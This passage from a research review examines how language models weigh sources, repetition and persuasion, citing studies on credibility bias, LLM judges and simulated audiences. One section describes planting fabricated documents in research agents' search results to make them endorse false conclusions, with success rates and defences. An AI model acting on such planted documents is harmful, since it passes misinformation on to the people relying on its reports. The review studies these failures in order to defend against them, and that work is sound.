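D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second term penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

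The researchers trained the student model on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. They also instructed it to consider the credibility of the sources. When the government's answer competed with a repeated answer that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points (79.2%). The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the competing answer came from social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

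This is a promising result from one small model on one artificial task. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicate tables would have worked just as well in their experiment, and that they do not know whether the training would help with realistic documents. The training could also teach a model to discount agreement between documents even when two investigators reached the same conclusion separately.

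### False documents in a research agent's search results

A research agent uses a language model to plan a series of searches, read the results and write a report. It has more opportunity than a simple detector to check a suspicious source. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do check such sources.

For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents supporting it. The documents varied in format and in the authority of the institution that had supposedly produced them. The researchers kept 5,933 documents, all of which five language models with search access had classified as misleading. They added some of these to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. An agent's report counted as a failure if it endorsed the false conclusion,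 but not if it only mentioned it.

No report reached the false conclusions without the false documents, but an average of 54.7% did with a single one. The next table shows how this rate depended on the documents when the agents could find three false ones. It also includes Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google that received the documents as files while still searching the web.

| Documents | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
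|---|---|---|
| Papers from high-authority institutions | 61.0% | 54% |
| Papers from medium-authority institutions | 57.7% | 46% |
| Papers from low-authority institutions | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blogs from high-authority institutions | 53.0% | 41% |
| News articles from high-authority institutions | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media posts from high-authority institutions | 37.5% | 28% |

The institution's authority affected Gemini far more than the open-source agents, which still accepted the false conclusion almost half the time when the institution had little authority. Format had a similar effect on both. But papers differ from posts in more than their label, since they usually include methods, figures and references, which could make a false conclusion look better supported. Blogs were also more effective than news articles, the opposite of what one would expect if the agents judged formats only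 by reputation.

Repetition had a different effect here than it had on conflicting tables. In the open-source agents, increasing the number of false documents from one to five raised the average rate only from 54.7% to 58.3%. Gemini's rate doubled from 27% with one document to 54% with three, then stayed about the same.

The timing of the documents mattered more. The open-source agents accepted the false conclusion in 40.5% of cases when they received the documents before starting their research, and in 85.5% when they received them just before writing the report. Agents that received the documents earlier seem to have had a chance to find evidence against the false conclusion during their research.

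The agents may have been able to recognise the documents as false, since some of them ran on DeepSeek-V4 Pro, one of the models that had classified every document as misleading. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports the same problem in an experiment with six models and more than a million trials. Claude Opus 4.5 identified every invented statistic when asked to check each one separately, but when it combined several sources, invented statistics changed its estimate as much as valid ones did.

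Zhu and colleagues tried two defences, telling DeerFlow to verify important claims and having another agent check the finished report. Without these defences, 60% to 76% of reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the model. With both, 15% to 62% did. For Intern-S1-Pro, using both was slightly worse than using either alone, perhaps because the checking agent could find the same false documents again.

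### When a source is evidence

These results may not show bias, because a source's name can be evidence about a claim that the model cannot check. For example, a model should give more weight to an inflation figure from a national statistics office than to one from an anonymous account.

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a source should matter:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if the claim is true) / P(report if the claim is false)

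Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and an agency confirms it. If the agency confirms 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, its confirmation multiplies the odds by 90/20, or 4.5. The odds become 4.5 to 1, and the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to about 82%. If another agency with the same record checks the claim independently and also confirms it, the odds become 20.25 to 1 and the probability about 95%.

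A website that copies the first agency's statement without checking it adds no evidence. It would have copied it whether or not the claim was true, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 82%. The same applies to a source that repeats itself. The effect of showing one account's table twice is therefore the clearest bias in these experiments, regardless of how much one trusts government agencies or social media.

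An author's nationality is also poor evidence of an argument's quality. It would be relevant only if Chinese authors were more likely to write bad arguments for Taiwan's independence than good ones, and there is no reason to think so. DeepSeek's explanation, that few Chinese people would hold this view, might be a reason to doubt that the author was Chinese, but it isn't evidence about whether the argument is sound.

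The ranking of governments over newspapers and individuals is harder to judge. The invented sources had no record of being right or wrong, so the models could rely only on what such sources are usually like. Schuster and colleagues say no ranking is right in every context, since private interests can influence institutions and individuals sometimes know more. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

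A fairer test includes each source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, did this in scenarios where two sources disagreed and one had been right more often. They then swapped the records. If the sources differ only in their records, a model should switch to whichever now has the better one. They also varied whether the evidence was independent. The table shows results for six of their 13 models.

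| Model | Correctly identified the more reliable source | Change in choices when the records were swapped | Change in choices when independence varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 55.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
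| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points | 0.4 points |

All six models could nearly always tell which source was more reliable, but Qwen3.8-27B never used this information and GPT-6 Sol always did. Ignoring this information can be as much of a failure as trusting a source too much. GPT-6 Sol's low score for independence is less clearly a fault, because independence may have had little room to affect choices that the records already determined.

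Instructions helped more here than they did against repetition. Zhang and colleagues gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models a principle for weighing evidence. This increased the effect of swapping the records by 39.2 and 47.2 points, compared with a prompt that only set out the evidence in a structured list. A smaller Qwen model did not respond in the same way.

Some small models follow a source even when its stated track record makes its hints worthless. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". In other versions, the hint came from the user's friend or dog. The professor's hints had the largest effect, and the dog's hints had about the same effect as the friend's.

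The researchers then replaced these with a predictor of stated accuracy. On a question with four options, a predictor that is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random should multiply the odds of its answer by:

r / ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r)

If the predictor is 70% accurate, the odds that its answer is correct should rise sevenfold. They should not change at 25%, which is no better than guessing, and should fall at anything lower. Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B still moved towards the predictor's answer when its stated accuracy was 25%, and even when it was zero. They moved away from an option when the hint said it was not the answer, so they were not simply choosing whatever option the prompt mentioned. Both models are very small, and the result may not apply to the larger ones a platform would use.

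The University of Zurich's press release recommends asking a detector the same question with and without the source to find out how much the source influences it. If the two ratings differ, the one without the source is better for judging the quality of an argument. For a factual claim that the detector cannot check, that rating leaves out useful evidence, so a person should check whether the source's record justifies the difference. The release also suggests checking the result with a second model, but this would not have helped much in Germani and Spitale's experiment, where all four models lowered their ratings for the Chinese author.

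## Experiments in which a model is argued with

People talking with a language model can dispute its answer and keep giving reasons against it. A misinformation detector can face similar arguments when the author of a post appeals against a label, or when several models discuss a claim before giving a verdict. To test how well a model keeps to a correct answer when challenged, researchers ask it a factual question, confirm that it answers correctly, and then argue for a false answer over several messages. They repeat the question after each message and record whether and when the answer changes.

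The design of these experiments comes from *The Earth is Flat because...* (2023). Xu and colleagues argued for false claims in four ways: repeating the claim, giving reasons for it, citing a credible source, and appealing to emotion. These conversations led models to accept even the claim that the Earth is flat.

### A test with 1,236 questions

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Belief Systems?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) rebuilt this test and extended it to five models from 2024. They used 420 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, 368 about medical research, and 448 about whether a text contains implied hate speech. GPT-4o wrote the arguments for the wrong answers and was allowed to invent evidence.

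One sample question asks whether identical twins can be of different genders, and the listed correct answer is "no". The logical appeal describes a rare mutation, the credibility appeal cites a genetics institute, and the emotional appeal asks the reader to imagine holding a newborn boy and girl. Doctors have reported a few such pairs, usually ones in which one twin lost a Y chromosome early in development. So a model that changed its answer to "yes" would not clearly be wrong, but the test would count the change as a failure.

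Each conversation had up to four persuasive messages. In the repetition version, every message stated the false claim. In the other three versions, the first message stated the claim and the rest argued for it. The researchers left the model's answers to the repeated question out of the conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

They compared this baseline with six strategies, which changed one of three parts of the exchange:

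- **Source:** a note presented the persuader as a member of the model's group or as its supervisor.
- **Message:** GPT-4o rewrote the arguments more politely or added statistics.
- **Receiver:** an instruction told the model that it had low self-esteem or a certain level of confirmation bias.

The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of cases in which an initially correct model gives the wrong answer by the fourth message. If a model first answers 200 questions correctly and then gets 150 of them wrong, it scores 25. (The published formula divides by all the questions, including those the model got wrong at the start. If the researchers calculated the score that way, a model that knew less would look more robust, because it had fewer correct answers to lose.)

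The table shows the baseline scores, averaged over the four kinds of appeal.

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Size alone does not explain these differences, since Qwen 2.5-7B scored more than twice as high as a Llama model ten times its size. Four of the five models did worst on the medical questions. These questions are about findings from specialised research, so the models may have had little information that contradicted an invented finding.

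The choice of questions gave GPT-4o-mini an advantage. The researchers kept only those for which it gave its answer a probability of at least 95%, and then used the same questions for every model. The other models may have been unsure about many of the answers. Owusu and Feldman found that less confident models were more susceptible to anchors, and the same may be true of arguments. Selecting questions separately for each model would make the comparison fairer.

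The six strategies had no consistent effect. Presenting the persuader as a supervisor lowered Llama 3.3-70B's score on general knowledge from 45.3 to 31.6 but raised Mistral 7B's from 8.9 to 27.4. Polite wording raised Llama 3.2-3B's score from 4.3 to 23.5. Telling GPT-4o-mini that it had low self-esteem lowered its average score by 19.2 points, but this may show only that the model followed an instruction to play an insecure character.

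### Confidence ratings and training as defences

When Huang and colleagues had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer, robustness fell in nine of the 15 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell by 22 points on average across the baseline and the six strategies. Qwen 2.5-7B's baseline score on hate speech dropped from 61.1 to 4.9, but Mistral 7B's baseline score on general knowledge rose by 36.3 points.

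The models' initial confidence ratings also did not reliably predict whether they would change their answers. GPT-4o-mini's initial confidence averaged 4.56 when it kept its answer and between 4.11 and 4.34 when it later changed it. Qwen 2.5-7B, by contrast, had lower initial confidence in the answers it kept than in those it changed.

The researchers also tried two defences. One was an instruction to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. The other was adversarial fine-tuning of each model on 400 examples of successful persuasion, paired with responses that identified the tactic and kept the correct answer. The next table shows average robustness on separate test examples. The researchers drew these from cases in which persuasion had succeeded, so the scores are not comparable with the baseline scores above.

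| Model | No defence | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the problem in GPT-4o-mini but hardly helped the Llama models. The training method could be part of the reason, because the researchers tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service and the other models with a method that changes only a small number of parameters. But Mistral 7B improved greatly with the second method, so the difference in method cannot be the whole explanation.

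A score of 98.6 also does not show that GPT-4o-mini learned to judge arguments. The persuader was always wrong, as were the hints that Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues used, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100. Such a model would also ignore an author who used good evidence to appeal against a label.

### A user who only states a view

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user can change a model's answer by revealing an opinion without arguing for it. Their 160 prompts covered ten topics, including abortion, climate change, gravity and the angles of a triangle. They sent each prompt ten times to six models, including three released in late 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano.

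In half of the prompts, the user stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. Every prompt had a counterpart in which the user believed the opposite, so a model that ignored the user's view would match it half the time, whatever its own answer. In the other half of the prompts, the user also asked the model to focus on reasons and evidence that either supported or challenged the belief. The last column of the table shows how often the answer went in the requested direction.

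| Model | Matched the user's view | Opposed the user's view | Followed the request to support or challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 54.3% | 43.4% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 51.0% | 49.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.3% | 42.1% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.3% | 52.8% | 72.5% |

The user's stated belief had little effect on the models' answers. Only Qwen and GPT-5 Nano matched it significantly more than half the time. Gemini matched it in 50.3% of cases, which slightly understates its tendency to agree because it gave no clear yes or no in 7.6% of cases. Among its clear answers, about 54% matched.

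The explicit requests had a much larger effect, even on factual topics, but the answers are hard to interpret. A model told to "focus on reasons and evidence that challenge my own view" may treat this as a request to argue the other side. Some models denied that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees by citing curved surfaces, where the sum is different. Increasing the reasoning effort from medium to high made almost no difference.

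These results seem to conflict with those of Gutiérrez-Mandingorra and colleagues, who found that a user's opinion reduced accuracy more than any other misleading hint. The topics may explain the difference. Adas and colleagues chose facts that models have learned very well and controversies on which developers may have trained them to answer consistently. A user's opinion could have more effect when the question is obscure.

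### What moves two models in a discussion

When a model changes its answer during a conversation, the other speaker may not be the cause. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026) separated several influences by having two copies of the same model talk to each other (*Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, *Nature Communications*).

They gave each copy, or agent, an opinion on one of 12 statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The agents exchanged short messages for five rounds. After each round, the researchers measured both agents' opinions of the statement and of its negation, without adding these questions to the conversation. They then estimated how much each of four pulls contributed to the changes:

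pull = strength × e^(−t/τ) × (target − current opinion)

Here t is the round, counted from zero, and τ determines how slowly the pull fades. The expected change in an opinion is the sum of the four pulls. For example, if an agent at −1 talks to an agent at +1 and their interaction strength is 0.3, this interaction alone would move the first agent up by 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 points, in the first round.

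The four pulls differ in their targets, and each would look different in a conversation.

| Pull | Target | What it would look like | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default view | The model's usual opinion on the topic | Two agents told to call vaccination unnecessary both end up calling it necessary | Usually the largest |
| Interaction | The other agent's current opinion | Two agents who disagree move closer together | Usually second, but tended to be larger than the default pull in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast |
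| Agreement | "Strongly agree" | An agent agrees that pizza is better than sushi and also that it is not | Large in Llama-3.1-8B, moderate in two Mixtral models, near zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok, negative in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Anchoring | The first speaker's opening opinion | The second speaker moves towards that opinion even after the first speaker has abandoned it | Negative in five of six models, with little power to predict changes |

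The negative anchoring result means the second speaker tended to move slightly away from the opening opinion. Anchoring on a number in a prompt is therefore a poor guide to what happens in a discussion. Most changes occurred in the first round or two, whatever their cause.

Interaction mattered relatively more in GPT-4o-mini and Grok partly because these models changed their opinions least overall. The interaction pull depends only on the distance between two opinions, so it would be the same for a good argument and a bad one.

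The pull towards the default view may also include agents that stopped playing their assigned role. In an example from the preprint of the same work, the researchers told Llama to write as someone who strongly opposed vaccination, but it wrote that it did not promote such views. Its measured opinion before the discussion was almost +2.

On factual topics, a model's pull towards its default view protects it from false arguments only if that view is correct. To see whether they could change the default, Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages expressing different opinions about climate change, including some far from the scientific consensus. The default view shifted towards the opinions in the messages.

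### False claims among cooperating agents

Some systems have several agents discuss a question in the hope that they will correct each other's mistakes. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that all tried to answer correctly, although some had read a false passage. They used Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on questions about common sense, general knowledge and moral judgement.

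A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages, true or false, usually changed it by no more than six points. The style of the misinformation, such as rumour, propaganda or conspiracy theory, made little difference.

The researchers compared debates among three agents with a majority vote among three separate answers, exposing the same number of agents to the false passage in each. When one agent in three had read it, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions, debate followed by a vote was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent could persuade the others instead of being outvoted. Debate sometimes helped when two or three agents had read the passage, by up to 24 points when a vote followed the debate.

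The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed with the group more often. It was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed. A one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy with voting, and did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

In larger groups, a false claim can also spread through agents that repeat it. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents, in which one or two tried to persuade the rest on policy questions. Direct contact with a persuader predicted a change of opinion in the next round, and messages passed on by other agents had a smaller effect. A single persuader usually moved the group towards its own position, but with two opposing persuaders the average opinion ended close to the model's default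 view.

### Pressure, argument or copying

A model may change its answer for at least three reasons. It may yield to social pressure and give the answer the user seems to want. It may update on an argument, which is appropriate if the argument is good. Or it may copy the context, because a false answer in the prompt makes the same words more probable in the response. Most persuasion tests count all three as the same failure, but small changes to the conversation would help distinguish them.

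| Change to the conversation | If the model yields to pressure | If it updates on the argument | If it copies the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states the claim but gives no reasons | The answer still changes | The answer rarely changes | The answer still changes |
| The same argument comes from an unrelated document | The answer changes less often | The effect stays about the same | The effect stays about the same |
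| The user gives irrelevant reasons | The effect stays about the same | The answer changes less often | The effect stays about the same |
| The user mentions the false answer only to reject it | The answer stays correct | The answer stays correct | The answer may still change |

The timing of the changes provides some evidence, although Huang and colleagues did not set out to make these comparisons. The first message in each conversation stated the false claim without an argument. In the conversations with confidence ratings, about 82% of Llama 3.2-3B's changes came right after this message, so updating on an argument cannot explain them. Only 19% of GPT-4o-mini's changes came that early, while 48% came after the second message, which usually contained the first argument. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have responded to the arguments, although the second message also repeated the claim.

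Simple copying does not explain every result. Becker and colleagues found that false passages had little effect when they were irrelevant to the question, and Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues found that both of the small models they tested became less likely to choose an option when given a hint that it was wrong. But a relevant false passage contains both the wrong answer and apparent evidence for it, so either could cause its effect.

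Researchers also need to check whether any earlier message, however neutral, would have changed the answer. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) did this in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* by testing eight models with no earlier user message, with a neutral one, and with one expressing a cognitive bias. They used scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' test set and averaged the absolute values of the bias scores.

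Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.350 with no earlier message, 0.436 after a neutral message and 0.401 after a biased one. Because the neutral message raised the score more, the increase after the biased message is not evidence that the user's bias made the model more biased. Five of the eight models scored significantly lower after a biased message than after a neutral one, while Claude 3.5 Haiku scored higher. The scores don't measure the direction of bias, so some of the increase after a neutral message could reflect more erratic answers instead of stronger bias.

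## Comparisons with human ratings of persuasiveness and credibility

An argument that changes a model's answer may not persuade people. Some researchers test whether models can judge what persuades people by having them predict human reactions and comparing the predictions with people's actual reactions. Others compare models' credibility ratings with those of experts or volunteers.

A model can match human ratings without judging arguments the way people do. If a model and a group of readers each find 50 of 100 arguments convincing, their averages match even if they chose opposite halves. Agreement on individual arguments is a better test, but the model may still be using different cues. For example, longer replies often contain more evidence, so a model that favours length may pick the same replies as a reader who weighs the evidence. That model could still favour a weak argument that has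 been padded out, when the reader would not.

Agreement with human ratings is not always desirable. A model that predicts what persuades people should match them even when they are irrational. But people rate repeated claims as truer, and a model that did the same would be a worse judge of credibility.

### Predicting which argument wins

*Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used 833 political debates from debate.org, a now-closed website where members argued for or against a proposition and others voted on who was more convincing. Four models read the debates and answered "Pro", "Con" or "Tie". GPT-4 matched the majority vote in 60.5% of cases, and individual voters matched it in 60.7%. Llama 2 70B matched it in 24.9%, less than the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

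The researchers also described individual voters to the models and asked which side each voter would agree with after reading the debate. The models did about as well as paid crowdworkers, but neither group was very accurate. GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the crowdworkers. When predicting voters' opinions before the debate, the models and the crowdworkers all scored around 40%, while a conventional statistical model trained on data about other voters scored 58.3%.

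Later experiments used Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 807 pairs of replies to the same post. Only one reply in each pair had earned a delta, so random guessing would be right half the time.

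When the models saw both messages together, they tended to choose the second one regardless of content. The researchers therefore had them score each message separately from 1 to 10. The winning message got the higher score in 54% to 57% of pairs, or 59% to 62% when the models could also read the original post. In the most accurate method, the models scored each message on six persuasion strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation, and a small neural network trained on other pairs combined the scores. This method identified the winning message in 61% to 65% of pairs, with OpenAI's o3 achieving the highest accuracy.

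Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 3,016 pairs of replies from the same forum. The models saw one reply at a time, played the role of the original poster, and decided whether the reply had changed their view. The researchers measured agreement with the real posters using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

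Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, which was 50% because half of the replies had succeeded. GPT-5.5 had the highest kappa. It agreed with the posters about 58.9% of the time, which gives (0.589 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.178. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, at 0.079. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the original poster, but only about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. It was wrong in about 46% of cases in both roles. All eight models accepted fewer replies as observers, so a persuasion rate estimated by a model may depend more on its assigned role than on the arguments.

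Low agreement does not show that the models are worse than people at this task. Each delta records one person's reaction, and another reader might have reacted differently. Chen and colleagues also point out that some replies counted as failures may have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. A fairer test would compare the models' predictions with those of strangers, as Rescala and colleagues did.

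Earlier comparisons of models' persuasiveness ratings with people's had mixed results. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which the two correlated fairly well. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) cites another experiment in which they did not.

A model's judgement of how convincing a text is may not match the text's effect on the model's own answers. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), models answered controversial questions after reading two conflicting paragraphs. How often a paragraph determined the answer had little correlation with whether models judged it convincing when asked directly.

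### Length, citations and confident tone

Chen and colleagues also analysed which features of a reply were associated with successful persuasion. The table shows odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that replies with more of the feature were more likely to persuade, after accounting for the other features.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
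| Content that differs from the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Confident wording | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (not significant) | 1.05 |
| Words such as "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

The clearest difference is that people responded better to replies with new content, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are more responsive to formatting, but the odds ratios for lists are almost the same for people and models. The models' result may be statistically significant only because the analysis pooled the judgements of eight models.

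Emotional appeals also seemed less persuasive to the models than to the posters. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals persuaded 41.7% of the posters but 24.3% of the models on average. However, these made up 1% of the replies, or about 60.

These are correlations, and long replies may persuade because they contain better arguments. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the cues more directly, using pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the worse answer to add a cue, such as citations, and rewrote the better one to weaken or remove it. The researchers then discarded any pair for which Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the original human preference. The table shows how often a model that had chosen correctly switched to the worse answer after the rewrite.

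| Model | Length | Citations | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 28.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 17.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 13.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 5.9% |

Length had the largest effect on all six models. The smallest percentages in the table may partly reflect chance, since the models that Lukassen and colleagues tested changed up to 9% of their verdicts even when the prompt stayed the same. Across all 12 cues in the experiment, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong and 291 of its wrong verdicts became correct, a net loss of only about 2% of all its verdicts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 correct verdicts became wrong and 118 wrong verdicts became correct, a difference that chance cannot explain.

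Rewriting an answer can also change its quality, and the model that checked for this may have had some of the same biases. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) describes a similar test in which people checked the rewritten answers and found no measurable change in quality. That test also changed each cue in both directions, for example by adding citations in one version and "citation needed" tags in another.

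A judge's ordinary accuracy does not reliably predict how well it resists these cues. Zhou and colleagues tested two scoring models based on Llama 3.1 8B. Both were about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but the cues reversed 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's. The answers they judged came from general chatbot use, so the percentages could differ for news claims.

### Machine authorship

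Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, varied only the labels saying who wrote each passage. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which of two passages better matched a given style. The passages had no labels, correct labels, or swapped labels. The table shows how often the people and models chose GPT-4's passage.

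| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3, so both had the same bias, but it was much stronger in the models. The original labels named Queneau, whose fame could have influenced the choices, but the models' bias was about as large with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

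This seems to conflict with Germani and Spitale's experiment, where the label "an LLM" changed agreement ratings by less than a point. The form of the question may explain the difference. The models showed no preference between the two passages without labels, so a small preference based on the labels could decide their choice, but it would barely change a rating on a 100-point scale. Literary style is also more a matter of taste than most political arguments are.

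### Models in place of a human audience

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use models as the audience. Any bias in the audience model then affects the result. If the model favours long messages, the study will find that long messages are persuasive, and a developer who trains a chatbot on the results may get messages that are longer but no more convincing to people. Adding more simulated people does not solve this if the same model simulates them all. Using several models may not solve it either, since the models Chen and colleagues tested were more similar to one another than to people.

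*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* used models as both persuaders and audience, and found that stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more persuasive. Because the audience included no humans, the result shows only that stronger models were better at persuading other models.

In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) measured how much arguments changed the beliefs of simulated sceptics. Nine models played 18 invented people, including a Ghanaian fisherman and a Russian AI researcher living in Germany. One model wrote an argument about a tweet on Russia's war in Ukraine, and another model, playing a different person as the sceptic, read the argument. Before and after reading it, the sceptic answered five questions about whether the tweet was true. Roy scored each question from 0 to 1 using the probabilities of the possible answers.

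To compare the scores before and after the argument, Roy used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the probabilities before and after, M is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Schuster and colleagues used in training. The result is zero if the probabilities don't change. For example, if a sceptic first gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and then 50%, M is 65% and the result is about 0.05, using natural logarithms. A rise from 50% to 80% gives the same result.

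The measure therefore shows the size of a change but not its direction. Because the arguments could either support or oppose the tweet, a high score could mean that a model spread propaganda effectively or that it argued effectively against it. Roy describes an earlier benchmark that solved this problem by adding a plus or minus sign to the divergence.

Roy also normalised the five scores before comparing them, which can hide a change completely. If an argument raised all five scores from 0.2 to 0.8, each would still be one fifth of the total, and the divergence would be zero. Roy did not test whether the simulated sceptics reacted as people would.

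Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025), in *Persuasion at Play*, compared simulated people with real ones. Participants from six groups (rural, urban, female, male, young and old) judged whether claims were true after reading arguments on both sides, and three models judged claims while playing members of the same groups. The researchers measured agreement on individual claims with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.41 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.12 for Llama 3 70B and 0.03 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

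Borah and colleagues conclude that the models reflected differences between human groups, because urban and male participants were more accurate on average, and so were the models playing them. This is weak evidence, since only two people from each group read the arguments and two more served as controls. The paper also reports in one place that younger participants were more accurate and in another that older ones were. Even a real match between averages might only mean that the models had learned stereotypes about who believes misinformation.

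The people and the models also read different arguments. Those written by GPT-3.5 Turbo made people less accurate, while those written by people made the models more accurate. The opposite effects could come from the readers or from the arguments, and separating the two would require giving both groups the same texts.

### Rating news outlets

The experiment on Chinese headlines included only 20 human raters. In a larger comparison, published in *PNAS* by Walter Quattrociocchi's team, six models and groups of people, including experts, judged the credibility of hundreds of news websites. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, Sapienza University's October 2025 summary, describes the models' ratings as similar to the experts', "at least on the surface", but gives no figure for the agreement.

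In another part of the study, models and people worked as agents that chose sources and collected and combined information. People relied on rhetoric, style and emotion, while models relied more on the structure of the material and on words associated with reputation or ideology. The researchers also found systematic political biases in the models' ratings and attribute these to the training text.

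The difference in cues is not enough to establish the summary's conclusion that the models make word associations and do not reason critically. People's cues are not obviously better, since an emotional style is a poor guide to accuracy and a good reputation is often some evidence of it.

Structure and vocabulary would matter more as cues for an unfamiliar website. A model that relies on them could overrate the credibility of a new site that imitates an established newspaper, even if it agrees with experts about every well-known outlet. Researchers could test this by giving the same article the layout and vocabulary of different kinds of site. Agreement with experts about outlets is also weak evidence that a model can judge individual claims, because a reliable newspaper sometimes publishes a false story.

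### Intent, emotion and confidence

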